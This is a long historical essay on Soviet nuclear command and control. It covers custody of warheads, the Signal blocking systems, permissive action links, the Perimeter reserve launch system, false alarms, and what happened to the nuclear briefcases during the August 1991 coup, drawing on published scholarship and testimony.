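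Romania had an unusual reason to want a say in the use of nuclear weapons. In a note printed alongside Kramer's article, the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reports that in October 1963 the Romanian foreign minister secretly told the American secretary of state that Romania would stay neutral in any war caused by a Soviet action like the one in Cuba. The Romanians later added that they had no nuclear weapons on their soil and invited the Americans to check. As far as Garthoff knows, Moscow never found out. If Moscow had given Romania a key to the warheads, that key would have been held by a government that had already promised to stay out of such a war.

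Kramer suggests that without the Cuban crisis Moscow might have accepted a two-key system. This is speculative, and he admits that the most important documents are still in Russian archives. The crisis probably did rule out such a system, but Soviet leaders were already inclined to keep complete control, and the first agreements with East Germany and Czechoslovakia came before the crisis. One of Kramer's explanations for their refusal to share control also has little to do with Cuba. If Moscow had ever decided to use tactical nuclear weapons, it would have wanted its troops to fire before the battlefield situation changed, and East German officials might well have hesitated to approve strikes on West Germany.

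Exclusive Soviet custody also made planning harder for the allies, because they were not allowed to know about the warheads they had to plan for. Saichuk describes how, for many years, Bulgarian troops practised receiving warheads from a Soviet assembly brigade and flying them to the missile positions in their own Mi-4 helicopters. In a real war, the warheads would have made the last stage of the journey aboard allied aircraft, despite the rules about control. Because of the secrecy, nobody had told the Bulgarians how large or heavy a warhead was. They learned almost by accident that an Mi-4 could not carry one, and switched to the larger Mi-8. If war had come before then, the helicopters could not have delivered the warheads, and Saichuk thinks the theatre commanders would have had to ask Moscow to hit the Bulgarian missile units' targets with strategic missiles instead.

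## Warheads on missiles and the Soviet electronic blocking systems

The strategic missiles that might have had to replace the Bulgarians did not depend on helicopters. In the second half of the 1960s, the Soviet Union began to deploy intercontinental missiles in silos, where they could stay fuelled and ready for long periods. Earlier missiles needed so much preparation that waiting for the warhead was easier to accept. A silo missile could launch within minutes, so if its warhead had been kept in storage, fetching and fitting it would have caused nearly all of the delay.

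According to Podvig, the units responsible for nuclear weapons therefore installed the warhead once the missile was in its silo, then transferred custody of the armed missile to its crew. An R-12 regiment would have gone through much the same handover in a crisis, but for the silo missiles it happened in peacetime, and the crew had both missile and warhead from then on.

Blair (1992) writes in *Break-up of the U.S.S.R.* that by the end of the Cold War, automated control systems had replaced the custodians for armed strategic weapons on alert. The most important were electronic blocking systems, which concentrated physical control of the weapons at the top of the hierarchy. The General Staff held the codes that unlocked them.

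Blair was describing the system as it was in about 1991, and the blocking was probably not ready when the first warheads went into the silos. Podvig writes that launch orders at first went out over general-purpose military communications, and that Soviet planners gave little attention to command procedures during the 1960s. For some years, Soviet crews probably had armed missiles that they could launch without an unlocking signal from Moscow. Only rules and discipline required them to wait for a valid order. The Minuteman crews, whose unlock code was eight zeros, were in a similar position at the time.

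Soviet planners took up the question of command partly because of a dispute about missiles. In the second half of the 1960s, rival design bureaus promoted different missiles and, with them, different ideas of how to fight a nuclear war. Podvig reports that the dispute became known as the "small civil war" and that the government set up a high-level commission to settle it. The commission recommended that the Soviet Union be able to absorb an attack and then retaliate. That required hardened silos and a way to get a launch order to them after nuclear weapons had begun to explode on Soviet territory. Ordinary cable and radio links were unlikely to be good enough.

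The designers worked on preventing unauthorised launches at the same time. They studied how many people should take part in a decision, and they aimed to make an unauthorised launch no more likely than a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Podvig cites a 2002 interview with Gennady Khromov for this. It is good evidence that the designers took the problem seriously, but weak evidence of how safe the missiles were. Such collisions are at least hundreds of thousands of years apart, so no amount of testing could have shown that the system met the target.

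### Sealed packets

The designers set out to replace a system called Monolit. Yarynich, whose 2003 book is the main source on all these systems, describes Monolit as a combination of coded signals and sealed packets. When the centre sent a signal, officers at the command post opened a packet kept for that purpose.

A sealed packet kept the instructions secret until officers needed them, and officers could confirm that an order was genuine by checking the signal against the packet's contents. The seal also showed whether anyone had opened the packet early, but it couldn't stop them from doing so, and nothing in the packet was connected to the missile.

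Monolit was also slow because, by Yarynich's account, officers struggled to cut the packets open. Losing a minute hardly mattered for an R-12 regiment that needed hours to prepare its warheads. For a silo missile with its warhead fitted, opening the packet could take up a good part of the time between the order and the launch. A recall order would have had to pass down the same links and reach officers who were already acting on the original order.

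### From Signal to Signal-A

The first automated replacement, Signal, came into use in 1967 and 1968. It could transmit only thirteen fixed commands, so an officer at a missile unit no longer had to take down a message and work out its meaning.

Signal's short, fixed list of commands gave the centre speed and certainty. The commands were hard to misread, and a general could not use the system to send an order that was not on the list. But Signal passed commands to people, and did not by itself stop a crew from firing. An officer still had to carry out a genuine command.

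The remote control equipment at the launcher was the more important step for negative control, because commanders could use an outside signal to control whether the launcher worked as well as to instruct the crew. If the code from higher command had not arrived, a crew could turn its keys correctly and nothing would happen.

Blair distinguishes two ways the centre could use such connections. Blocking devices physically impeded the unauthorised use of a weapon, while separate electronic systems let higher headquarters quickly disable missile launchers and subordinate command posts. A blocking device stays on until somebody lifts the block, so it works even if the centre does not know that anything is wrong. To disable a launcher, the centre has to learn of the problem in time and decide to act.

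This is why the Soviet system also carried information upwards. Blair lists among its main safeguards "elaborate feedback loops" that let higher authorities watch subordinate units closely. It is unclear which version of Signal first made this possible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* mentions a few cases from the 1990s in which individual silos or regiments reported to the centre that they were in "combat mode". The main system was able to prevent an accidental launch. These cases suggest that the blocking was more reliable than the equipment that produced the reports.

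In the 1970s, Signal-M extended the centre's control to the launch itself. According to FAS, by the end of the Cold War the General Staff could launch missiles in two ways. It could send the unlocking and launch codes to the commanders of individual weapons, who would carry out the launch, much as in the American system. Or it could launch land-based missiles directly from command centres near Moscow or elsewhere, bypassing the intermediate headquarters and the missile crews.

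Remote launch is mainly a form of positive control, because the missile could still be fired if an attack had killed the crew or the crew had lost its nerve. But it also removed the crew as a check on the people above it. The Los Angeles Times (1991) quoted Blair as saying that the Soviets "went fairly overboard with their infatuation with automation". According to the newspaper, the arrangement kept control at the political centre but was far more vulnerable to an irrational decision there, because whoever had the launch codes could fire the missiles directly.

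Blair dated this automation to the early 1980s, while Yarynich's account puts remote launch in the 1970s. Both may be right, since Blair was speaking of many of the newest weapons, including missiles on mobile launchers, and equipping the whole force must have taken years after the first units had Signal-M.

Gennadi Pavlov, who had served for 30 years in the command that ran the land-based missiles, explained to a Senate panel in September 1991 that each stage in the release of the weapons had a time limit. If the time ran out before the next stage was complete, the blocking came back on automatically. Without such a limit, an order that stalled halfway could have left missiles unlocked and waiting for one more signal, possibly for hours.

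Signal-A followed from 1985. It is usually credited with allowing the centre to retarget missiles remotely, so that crews would not have had to do it at the silo. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book that Podvig edited in 2001, describes a launch order that fits a system of this generation. The order contained a unique code to authenticate it, a code for the chosen mode of operations, and the release codes. A single message therefore replaced the signal, the packet and the crew's compliance that a launch had once required. The order could not pass through the system until the leadership had issued the preliminary command, which connected the links.

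This made the missiles depend on a working system. FAS reports that the central command system of the late 1990s periodically went into a "loss of regime" mode, a neutral state in which it could not send commands. Because blocked missiles cannot fire, such a failure is safe in peacetime, but during an attack it might have left the force unable to launch, at least until a backup took over.

### What people mean by a Soviet PAL

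According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), Blair and Pavlov said at the September 1991 hearing that all Soviet long-range weapons on land and at sea had electronic locks called permissive action links. No one could fire the weapons without special codes from the leadership to release the locks. People have used this term for several different things.

The General Staff's codes and the Monolit packets authenticated orders, showing that they were genuine. American launch crews also authenticate orders, by comparing a code in the message with one they hold. In both countries, authentication protects against a forged order but not against a crew prepared to fire without any order.

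Blocking the launch system does protect against such a crew. The missile stays in its silo, or the aircraft cannot release its bomb, until a code arrives. The American counterpart is the coded switch on bombers and land-based missiles. The Soviet system Blair describes seems to be of this kind, since the General Staff's codes controlled devices that "physically prevented the illicit firing" of strategic weapons. These devices act on the firing of the missile, which is a separate event from the detonation of the warhead.

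A PAL in the strict sense is part of the nuclear weapon. The US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) calls the American devices "electro-mechanical supplements to the administrative controls" on the use of nuclear weapons. The warhead of the Pershing, an American missile stationed in West Germany, contained one of these devices. A Pershing could stand on alert with its warhead fitted, and anyone who took the warhead would have taken the lock with it.

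Whether the block is on the launcher or inside the weapon matters most when a weapon leaves its proper place. A warhead on a missile in a silo is very difficult to steal, so a block on the launcher addresses the most likely danger, that the crew will fire the missile without authorization. A nuclear artillery shell is small and easier to steal, and a howitzer has no launch computer to block, so any electronic lock has to be inside the shell.

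It is uncertain how many Soviet strategic warheads also had an internal lock. Events in Ukraine after the Soviet Union broke up suggest some barrier to arming them, but don't show where it was. Sokov, in *Controlling Soviet/Russian Nuclear Weapons in Times of Instability*, writes that officers in control of some strategic missiles and aircraft there swore allegiance to Ukraine. This gave the new government the ability to use the delivery vehicles, but reportedly not to arm the weapons.

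Ukraine is the best available test of what central blocking can do after the people around the weapons change sides. According to Blair, Ukraine paid missile support personnel, decided their promotions and required them to take the oath. Under the older system, loyal custodians would have had to keep the warheads from disloyal missile units. In 1992 the warheads were already on the missiles, and Moscow could still launch them because it kept the codes.

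Ukraine did get a partial veto. President Kravchuk could apparently cut communications at the headquarters of the 43rd Rocket Army in Vinnytsia, through which Moscow's orders normally passed to the Ukrainian missile fields. Because the missiles worked only when they received a signal, anyone who controlled the signal's route could block their use without knowing any codes. However, Moscow could bypass the headquarters in an emergency, which weakened the veto.

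Blair did not think the codes would have protected the weapons indefinitely. Safeguards of this type give a functioning organisation a limited time to regain control. If the military had fallen apart, or if its units had helped the people trying to seize a weapon, that time might have run out.

Blair and Pavlov told the senators that, as a further safeguard, operational Soviet missiles carried explosive charges that could destroy them after an accidental or mistaken launch or if they went off course. American missiles carried such charges only on test flights. Here the Soviet side relied more on technology than the American side did, the reverse of the usual picture. The charges also gave the centre a last chance to prevent a disaster after every other measure had failed.

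### When the locks arrived

According to some Western accounts, the Soviet Union adopted nuclear locks by the end of the 1960s. Podvig writes that they arrived "much later". These accounts differ less than they seem to, because Podvig is comparing the locks with the arrangements that the Twelfth Main Directorate took over in 1958, and a date in the 1970s would be much later than that.

It also depends on what counts as a lock. The following order is the most likely:

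| What arrived | Probable date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Automated transmission of fixed commands | 1967–68 | Yarynich on Signal |
| Central blocking of strategic missiles | Between the late 1960s and the late 1970s | Yarynich on the launcher equipment and Signal-M |
| Locks on new tactical weapons | Early 1980s | Brookings |

The last date comes from Brookings' *Russian nuclear policy and the status of detargeting*, which states that Russian tactical weapons built before the early 1980s lack PALs. A writer discussing strategic missiles could therefore reasonably give a date ten years earlier than one discussing artillery shells. A Western analyst might also have learned that the Soviet missile forces had a new centralised control system, Signal, in 1968 and called it a lock, although it did not block anything.

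This reconstruction is weakest on the remote control equipment at the launchers. If the first silo missiles to receive it, around 1968, could no longer fire without a code, the Western accounts are right about at least part of the strategic force. If the early equipment only relayed commands and the blocking came with Signal-M, Podvig's wording is better. The second seems a little more likely, since Podvig describes the first silo crews as taking custody of armed missiles and receiving their orders over ordinary channels.

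Counting the sources on each side cannot settle this, because most of them draw on the same few people. Blair's account rests partly on interviews with former officers of the Strategic Rocket Forces, and he prepared his 1991 testimony with one of them. The 2001 chapter on command and control says that there is almost no information about the Russian system, and takes most of its description from Blair's later work and some from Yarynich. Podvig (2025) relies heavily on Yarynich's book. The copy of that book now available online was scanned from one that Blair lent, as Dill (2015) explains in *C3*. These were well-informed people and they may all be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent witnesses would be.

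### Weapons without locks

The blocking covered the strategic missiles far more thoroughly than anything else.

| Soviet weapons | Who held the warheads in peacetime | Electronic locks by 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | Missile crews | All |
| Ballistic missiles on submarines | The crew, once aboard | All |
| Bombs and missiles for long-range aircraft | Custodians, in stores | Unclear |
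| Army missiles and artillery | Custodians, in stores | None on older weapons |
| Anti-aircraft missiles | Separate technical units nearby | None on older weapons |
| Naval torpedoes and other short-range naval weapons | The crew, when aboard | None on older weapons |

The submarine entry is the most surprising, because Soviet missile submarines could not fire without a code from shore at a time when American ones still could. The Soviet navy must have had the same trouble reaching submerged boats that discouraged the American navy from adopting such controls, and the leadership evidently preferred to accept it. Relay stations were to send the launch order and the codes to the submarines. Communication is much easier at the pier, and FAS reports that crews of docked submarines had shown that they could launch from there within 9 to 15 minutes of receiving an order.

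The sources do not make clear what blocking systems, if any, Soviet bombers had. The 1991 testimony mentions only land-based and sea-based weapons. Bombers did not carry nuclear weapons in peacetime, so a block on the aircraft would have added much protection only in wartime, once the custodians had released the bombs and crews had loaded them.

Separate storage still protected most tactical weapons against unauthorised use. Sokov writes that the Twelfth Main Directorate had custody of them in 1990 and kept them in specially built stores, some next to military bases and some at a distance. Verkhovtsev's list of the principles the directorate uses to protect warheads against unauthorised use is entirely organisational and does not include locks. The directorate now gives everyone who works with warheads a polygraph test and also checks for drug use. Verkhovtsev justifies this focus on people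 by saying that staff mistakes and unauthorised actions cause between 50 and 90 per cent of accidents in dangerous and complex technical systems.

Pavlov, who had served with strategic missiles, told the senators that he saw almost no chance of an unauthorised launch of one, but the Deseret News' *Possibility of un-OK'd nuking called real threat* quotes him as calling the unauthorised launch of short-range weapons a "real threat". His main reason was that the units operating them had more autonomy. As a missile officer, he may have been inclined to judge his own service more favourably than the others, but his point is hard to dismiss because the units with more autonomy were also the ones whose older weapons had no locks.

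The danger of relying on guards became clear in Azerbaijan in January 1990, when nationalists reportedly tried to seize tactical nuclear weapons near Baku. In one of several accounts that Sokov collects, the Russian journalist Mikhail Khodarenok says attackers captured the commander of a mobile technical unit that served the air defence forces, and the two sides exchanged fire. The unit held out only because it had already received orders to dig trenches.

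Sokov's other main account comes from an anonymous participant, and a source in a different agency confirmed its outline. Several Tu-22M3 bombers had landed near Baku to take nuclear weapons to Russia. As the crews prepared to leave with the weapons aboard, a crowd of civilians occupied the runway, and personnel at the base heard that armed men were coming in trucks or buses. The leading captain had his crew fire the bomber's automatic cannon into the concrete and move the line of fire slowly towards the crowd. The people ran, and the aircraft took off.

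No independent source confirms Khodarenok's story, and nobody has established how many weapons were in Azerbaijan or whether they had locks. If they were of the older type, only the guards and the aircrew protected them. A lock would have given the army time to recover a stolen weapon before anyone could use it. The Soviets responded by moving the weapons. Sokov believes that by the spring of 1991 tactical weapons remained only in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, and that most or all of the withdrawn ones were in central "S"-class stores.

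That move also caused problems. Bookkeeping was often poor, and crews sometimes chose a storage site just because it was close or had space. Some sites held more warheads than permitted, and their staff had trouble controlling temperature and humidity. In 1992 Blair recommended, among other things, destroying the weapons that lacked modern PALs, which would also have dealt with the storage problem. Some years later, Brookings estimated that Russia had 22,000 tactical weapons and warned that spreading them among the forces again would be unsafe because they had the poorest safeguards of any type.

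### Readiness and the locks

The order of events suggests that the Soviet Union introduced electronic blocking because it had begun keeping warheads on missiles. It put warheads on its silo missiles in the second half of the 1960s, and central blocking seems to have followed, perhaps within a few years and perhaps only after ten. The Soviet Union also fitted the blocks first to the weapons it had taken from the custodians, and was slower to fit them to those that stayed in storage, which supports the same explanation.

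This is also a problem for the argument that the Cuban crisis persuaded Soviet leaders to introduce technical locks, above all for weapons abroad. The weapons that had worried Moscow in Cuba were mostly tactical, as were many of those it later stored in Eastern Europe. If Cuba had been the main reason for the locks, tactical weapons would probably have received them first, but they seem to have received them last. Cuba may have made the leaders more interested in locks, but where they were installed depended on the silo missiles.

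The navy fits this pattern less well. Its crews took custody of nuclear torpedoes in the late 1950s, and if the Brookings date is right for naval weapons, new ones had no locks for more than twenty years. Captains therefore carried weapons as ready as any in a silo, with far less to restrain them. Giving up central custody created a need for locks but did not always lead to their installation. A central block was practical for a silo because it had a permanent cable to headquarters, which a submerged submarine lacked. The difference in destructive power probably mattered too, since a single intercontinental missile could have destroyed a city and started a general war.

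The opposite view, that locks made greater readiness possible, also has some merit. In the United States, the services accepted PALs partly because locked weapons could be dispersed in a crisis. The clearest Soviet example is probably the mobile missiles of the 1980s, which could leave their bases with warheads fitted and hide from an attack. A leadership that had kept bombs in stores miles from the runway seems unlikely to have let armed intercontinental missiles travel the countryside with only the crews' discipline as a safeguard. Blair made the related point at the 1991 hearing that although the procedure looked cumbersome, its designers meant it to streamline command, so that the leadership could release the weapons within the flight time of an attacking ballistic missile.

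But where Soviet leaders saw no urgent need for speed, they kept warheads separate from the forces that would use them, even after adding locks. New tactical weapons apparently had locks after the early 1980s, and the Soviet Union could have distributed them among its troops, as the United States had done in Europe. In 1990 these weapons were still in the custodians' stores, and the bombers were still kept without their bombs.

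## Launch authority under attack and during the August 1991 coup

A missile that fires only on a signal from Moscow is useless if an attack destroys Moscow before anyone sends the signal. Its safety also depends on the people in Moscow who can send that signal. Soviet designers prepared for an attack with a launch procedure in several steps and a reserve system that used rockets to broadcast orders. They also tried to prevent any leader from ordering a launch alone. In August 1991, however, several leaders acted together and cut off the president and his nuclear briefcase at his holiday house in Crimea.

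### From warning to launch

In peacetime, the strategic forces physically could not carry out a launch order. The table combines Podvig's 2025 account with the 2001 chapter *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* to show how the procedure would probably have worked under a surprise attack in the 1980s.

| Step | Who acted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Early-warning crews, then duty officers of the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff | Leaders learned of an apparent attack |
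| Conference | General secretary (later president), defence minister, Chief of the General Staff | They agreed on what to do |
| Preliminary command | The same leaders, through their terminals | A launch order could now pass through the system |
| Confirmation | The General Staff, using detectors | Moscow knew that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory |
| Launch order | The leadership, through the General Staff | Codes reached the launchers and released the missiles |

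The warning system graded its alarms, from "a single target" up to "a massive launch". The most serious ones probably went to the top leadership automatically, and lower-ranking officers assessed them afterwards. Senior commanders had terminals that showed the size of the attack and the area where the warheads would probably land. The leaders held their conference over a separate secure network. No reliable information exists on exactly who had to take part.

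After the preliminary command, the missiles stayed in their silos until a second message arrived with the codes. Podvig therefore thinks that leaders would not have found the first command prohibitively hard to issue. Strategic missiles take 15 to 30 minutes to arrive, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), and a general secretary woken at night could use a few of those minutes to prepare for retaliation without committing himself to it. Podvig believes that Soviet leaders might have treated a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, as a probable accident and chosen not to retaliate.

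The preliminary command also authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch by itself if the leadership was lost and certain other conditions were met. This resembled American predelegation, except that Eisenhower's instructions were always in force, while the Soviet authority took effect only after the leaders had issued the preliminary command in a crisis.

According to the 2001 chapter, the supreme commander also needed a "missile attack" signal from the warning system before he could order a launch. There would have been no such signal before a first strike, so officers at the central command post would have had to generate one by hand. They needed orders from both the supreme commander and the defence minister to do this, so neither man could have launched a first strike alone.

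### False alarms and a false order

In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an automatic combat-alert order to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, from the central command post down to the divisions. One division obeyed. Everyone else recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it.

Podvig takes the story from Yarynich, who calls the order a "preliminary command". The term makes the incident sound worse than it was, because Yarynich uses it differently. The order would have raised the forces' readiness, as in a crisis, but it did not enable a launch.

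The number of officers who spotted the error is reassuring, but they also disregarded an order that had come through the proper channel. Podvig does not explain how they knew it was a mistake. Their checks worked well if something was wrong with the order's form. But if they could not believe that war was coming, they might also have ignored a genuine order on an equally quiet day, and only the division that obeyed would have been ready.

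In January 1978 the commander of an early-warning radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how it worked, without telling his superiors. The computer reported a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody had begun the launch procedure.

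The best-known alarm came in September 1983, when software misread satellite data and reported several American missiles in flight. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false, partly because a real attack would not have used so few missiles. Podvig argues that people exaggerate the danger, since the worst likely outcome was a preliminary command. His argument is persuasive about the risk of a launch within minutes. But relations were very tense that autumn, and according to the 2001 chapter, the other side can read a move to high alert as willingness to strike. A mistaken preliminary command might have started a crisis even though it could not launch a missile.

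In January 1995 Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket, and the next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase. Podvig doubts that claim. No disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the briefcases on the day of the launch, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after.

### Perimeter

If the leaders had issued the preliminary command and then died in the attack, the reserve command post would have had to establish that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. It could then have sent the launch order through Perimeter, a reserve communication system whose command rockets carried radio transmitters. These rockets would have flown over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the order and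 the codes. Missiles in silos could have launched without any action by their crews.

Western readers learned of the system largely from *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), a newspaper article based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. American officials corroborated key details. Blair describes a test on 13 November 1984 that began in a simulated war room in Leningrad. The General Staff sent a message to a special radio station in the Moscow military district, which passed a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order to them, and one missile launched toward a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both flights, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual.

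Blair called this system a doomsday machine. A radio station could operate on its own once it received a General Staff message containing part of the unlock codes. When electronic devices detected a break in communications and nuclear explosions nearby, they assembled a launch order. A small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", but the rest was automatic.

Podvig, who relies on Yarynich for much of this, agrees that Perimeter could bypass the missile crews but denies that it made the decision to launch. In his account, somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before ordering a launch. He admits that no outsider knows how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had.

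The two accounts may describe much the same equipment. A team that has to perform mechanical steps can refuse, so even in Blair's version a few people could stop a launch. The accounts differ on whether the system's designers expected those people to use their judgement or just to follow the procedure.

The best evidence for Podvig's side is a 1985 paper by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee department for military industry. Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes Belyakov's complaint that officials had neglected a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which the top command would switch on in a crisis after notifying the adversary. Belyakov would hardly have complained if the November 1984 test had already shown such a system working.

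The 2001 chapter reports that the original plan for Perimeter included an automatic mode. Once activated, this mode would have launched the command rockets unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. The planners dropped it because they might have been unable to stop the countdown.

Former Soviet officials have given different accounts. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents a Pentagon contractor's study based on interviews with them. General Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had explored automatic triggers but halted the work after finding them too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said that it had deployed a trigger, for use only in crises. The trigger they described is close to the arrangement Belyakov wanted, so they may have been remembering the proposal.

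More likely than not, people kept the decision to launch. But they would have been a few officers in a bunker who had lost contact with all their superiors and had little information except from their instruments. Blair compared them to American commanders, who could order retaliation in similar circumstances.

Perimeter also gave Soviet leaders less reason to launch on a false alarm. A leader who trusted that his forces would retaliate even if he were killed could wait until he was sure the attack was real.

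### Would Moscow have launched on warning?

According to the 2001 chapter, in a book that Podvig edited, the main option in Soviet doctrine was the "counterstrike or launch-on-warning strike", and an extensive programme to make such a strike possible began in the 1970s. Podvig writes in his 2025 paper that Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it in favour of retaliating after an attack. In the early 1980s they began moving to what he calls launch from under attack, in which they would launch missiles only after the first enemy warhead had exploded, while others were still arriving.

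Part of the difference comes from translation. The Russian term *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, roughly a "retaliatory-meeting strike", often appears in English as launch on warning. Gennady Khromov, who had worked on Soviet strategic programmes since the 1960s, told Podvig that it meant a launch after some warheads had landed. A strike on warning alone had a different name, and Khromov said the Soviet Union never relied on that kind of strike.

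The two accounts also differ on what the leaders had to wait for before ordering a launch. In the 2001 account it was a "missile attack" signal, based on satellites and radar or on radar alone, while in the 2025 account it was nuclear explosions. If the later version is right, the leaders accepted that they might lose Moscow before they could retaliate, which explains why they needed reserve command posts and Perimeter.

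Podvig gives two main reasons for their choice. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, so the Soviet Union could have waited and still retaliated. It also had no radars far forward of its territory, so its leaders would have had too little time to decide on warning alone. Satellites could confirm an attack but did not add much time. The military was also content with a fairly small retaliation. The assumption in one Soviet document was that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States.

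Other evidence is less clear. In the material that Burr and Savranskaya published, witnesses recall that Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, opposed launch on warning and forbade anyone even to discuss it. The same material indicates that defence leaders later put more emphasis on it, though the interviews may also suffer from the translation problem. Podvig concedes that the system technically allowed a launch on warning. The Soviet leaders therefore probably had the option, disliked it, and never had to decide within fifteen minutes whether to use it.

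The Carnegie Endowment notes that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever explicitly said it preferred to wait until after an attack to launch. Dvorkin (2015), a Russian specialist on nuclear forces, saw no reason to believe that either country had since given up launch on warning.

Russian doctrine now openly mentions launch on warning. In the 2020 version, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were attacking it or its allies. In 2024 the government added reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", which covers aircraft as well as missiles. Podvig accepts that this points to a launch based only on sensors, but he suspects the wording may mainly have been meant to make an attacker less certain. Russia's geography has not changed, and he expects its basic procedure hasn't either.

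### Foros, 18 August 1991

All these arrangements were designed on the assumption that the threat to the leadership would come from outside, but on 18 August 1991 it came from within President Mikhail Gorbachev's own government. A group calling itself the Emergency Committee put him under house arrest at Foros, in Crimea, where he was on holiday. The group included the vice-president, Gennady Yanaev, the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the KGB chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov.

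*Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin 2004) is the fullest account in English of what happened to the president's nuclear briefcase, and translates parts of a book by the prosecutors who investigated the coup. The briefcase, code-named Cheget, was a portable terminal for authorising the use of nuclear weapons. Gorbachev had one, Yazov another, and General Mikhail Moiseyev, the Chief of the General Staff, the third.

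Nine General Staff officers had come to Crimea with the president's terminal. Three at a time kept watch in a guesthouse about 100 metres from his house. The others stayed at a military holiday home in a nearby town, without a radio, television or telephone. The officers took orders only from the president, but the KGB controlled his communications and decided who could enter or leave the grounds.

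At 16:32 the equipment in the guesthouse signalled that every line was dead. The senior officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Kirillov, reached the local exchange by radio telephone and learned that it had no connection to anyone. A few minutes later General Valentin Varennikov, the commander of the Ground Forces and one of the plotters, told him that this was as it should be, that it would last 24 hours and that the president knew. Kirillov later questioned the KGB general responsible for the leaders' bodyguards, who replied that it was none of his business. Kirillov then tried his direct line to Gorbachev, which was also dead.

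In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who headed the General Staff division responsible for the president's terminal, heard about the break shortly after 17:00. According to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* (1992), he asked someone to look into it and went home as usual. The next morning a duty officer told him that a rock slide near Foros had damaged the cable. By then Boldyrev had heard about the Emergency Committee on the radio, and he testified that he understood "what kind of a rock-slide" it had been.

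The relief crew arrived at the gates that morning knowing nothing about the coup. A border guard colonel turned them away and gave them a transistor radio. On it they heard that Gorbachev was too ill to continue as president, though they knew he was in good health.

At 8:30 Boldyrev's superior ordered him to bring the terminal and its officers back to Moscow, but he could not telephone them until a deputy head of the KGB allowed it. The officers flew out that evening in the president's aircraft. Somebody had erased the terminal's memory, so it no longer worked.

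The General Staff could not reach its commander-in-chief for more than fifteen hours and did very little about it. Tsypkin attributes this inaction to decades of fear of the KGB. The officers may also have been less alarmed because they did not think they needed the president's briefcase to defend the country.

### The other two briefcases

It is still unclear what Yazov and Moiseyev could do once Gorbachev was cut off. Nikolai Sokov's chapter in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) gives the most alarming account. The people who knew the system best disagree with him and with one another.

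| Account | The launch system without Gorbachev's terminal |
|---|---|
| Boldyrev's testimony | The whole system was disabled |
| Tsypkin | Operators in Moscow switched off the other two briefcases, but the General Staff could still retaliate |
| Sokov | The other two briefcases gained full powers |
| Moiseyev, in The Moscow Times | He changed the codes and made all three briefcases useless |
| The prosecutor Stepankov, in The Moscow Times | The generals and the KGB had control, and the briefcase was not essential |

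Separating the authority to launch from the means of launching can reconcile most of these accounts. The briefcases carried authority, but the General Staff had the codes that unlocked the missiles. An unnamed Western analyst told The Moscow Times that most of the weapons could be physically released without the political leader's authorisation. Boldyrev may have meant only that the normal route through the president no longer worked, while Moiseyev and Stepankov were talking about who could fire the missiles.

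Sokov's account is harder to reconcile with Podvig's. Sokov says the power to authorise a launch passed to the other two men, Yazov and Moiseyev, only if the president had been out of contact for an extended period and a preliminary command had already gone out. The plotters met the first condition by cutting the president's lines of communication. Sokov seems to treat the raised alert of 19 August as meeting the second. But Podvig describes raising the alert and issuing the preliminary command as separate actions, as they were in the false order of the 1970s. If Podvig is right, Yazov and Moiseyev had less power than Sokov thinks. Sokov is also unsure whether they could have ordered a launch without an attack on the country.

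Moiseyev's loyalties matter because he ran the organisation that held the codes. On 22 August the Los Angeles Times' *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991) reported that he and Yazov had supported the coup. The newspaper corrected this the next day. Nobody had established that Moiseyev was a supporter, and Gorbachev, who had just appointed him defence minister, said he was not. Officials in Washington had conflicting reports. Tsypkin still counts him among the supporters, without giving specific evidence.

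Moiseyev is also the only source for the claim that he changed the codes, and after the coup he had good reason to present himself as a responsible guardian. Even if the claim is true, it is not entirely comforting, because he said he had shut the politicians out of the system and was in complete control of the arsenal himself.

Under the Soviet rules of succession, Vice-President Yanaev should have had a backup nuclear briefcase, but there is no evidence that anyone gave him one. His hands shook at his press conference, and Tsypkin writes that he was drunk throughout the coup. The commanders of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the Navy and the Air Force all doubted that the coup would succeed. Tsypkin cites well-informed sources who say that the three agreed to prevent the plotters from giving orders to the strategic forces.

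### The alert of 19 August

Even if they made such an agreement, the Emergency Committee raised the alert level of the nuclear forces on the morning of 19 August and lowered it again around midday, according to Sokov. Igor Kudrin, who commanded a missile submarine, later said that all the Northern Fleet's strategic submarines went on alert and that those at the pier had to be ready to launch from there.

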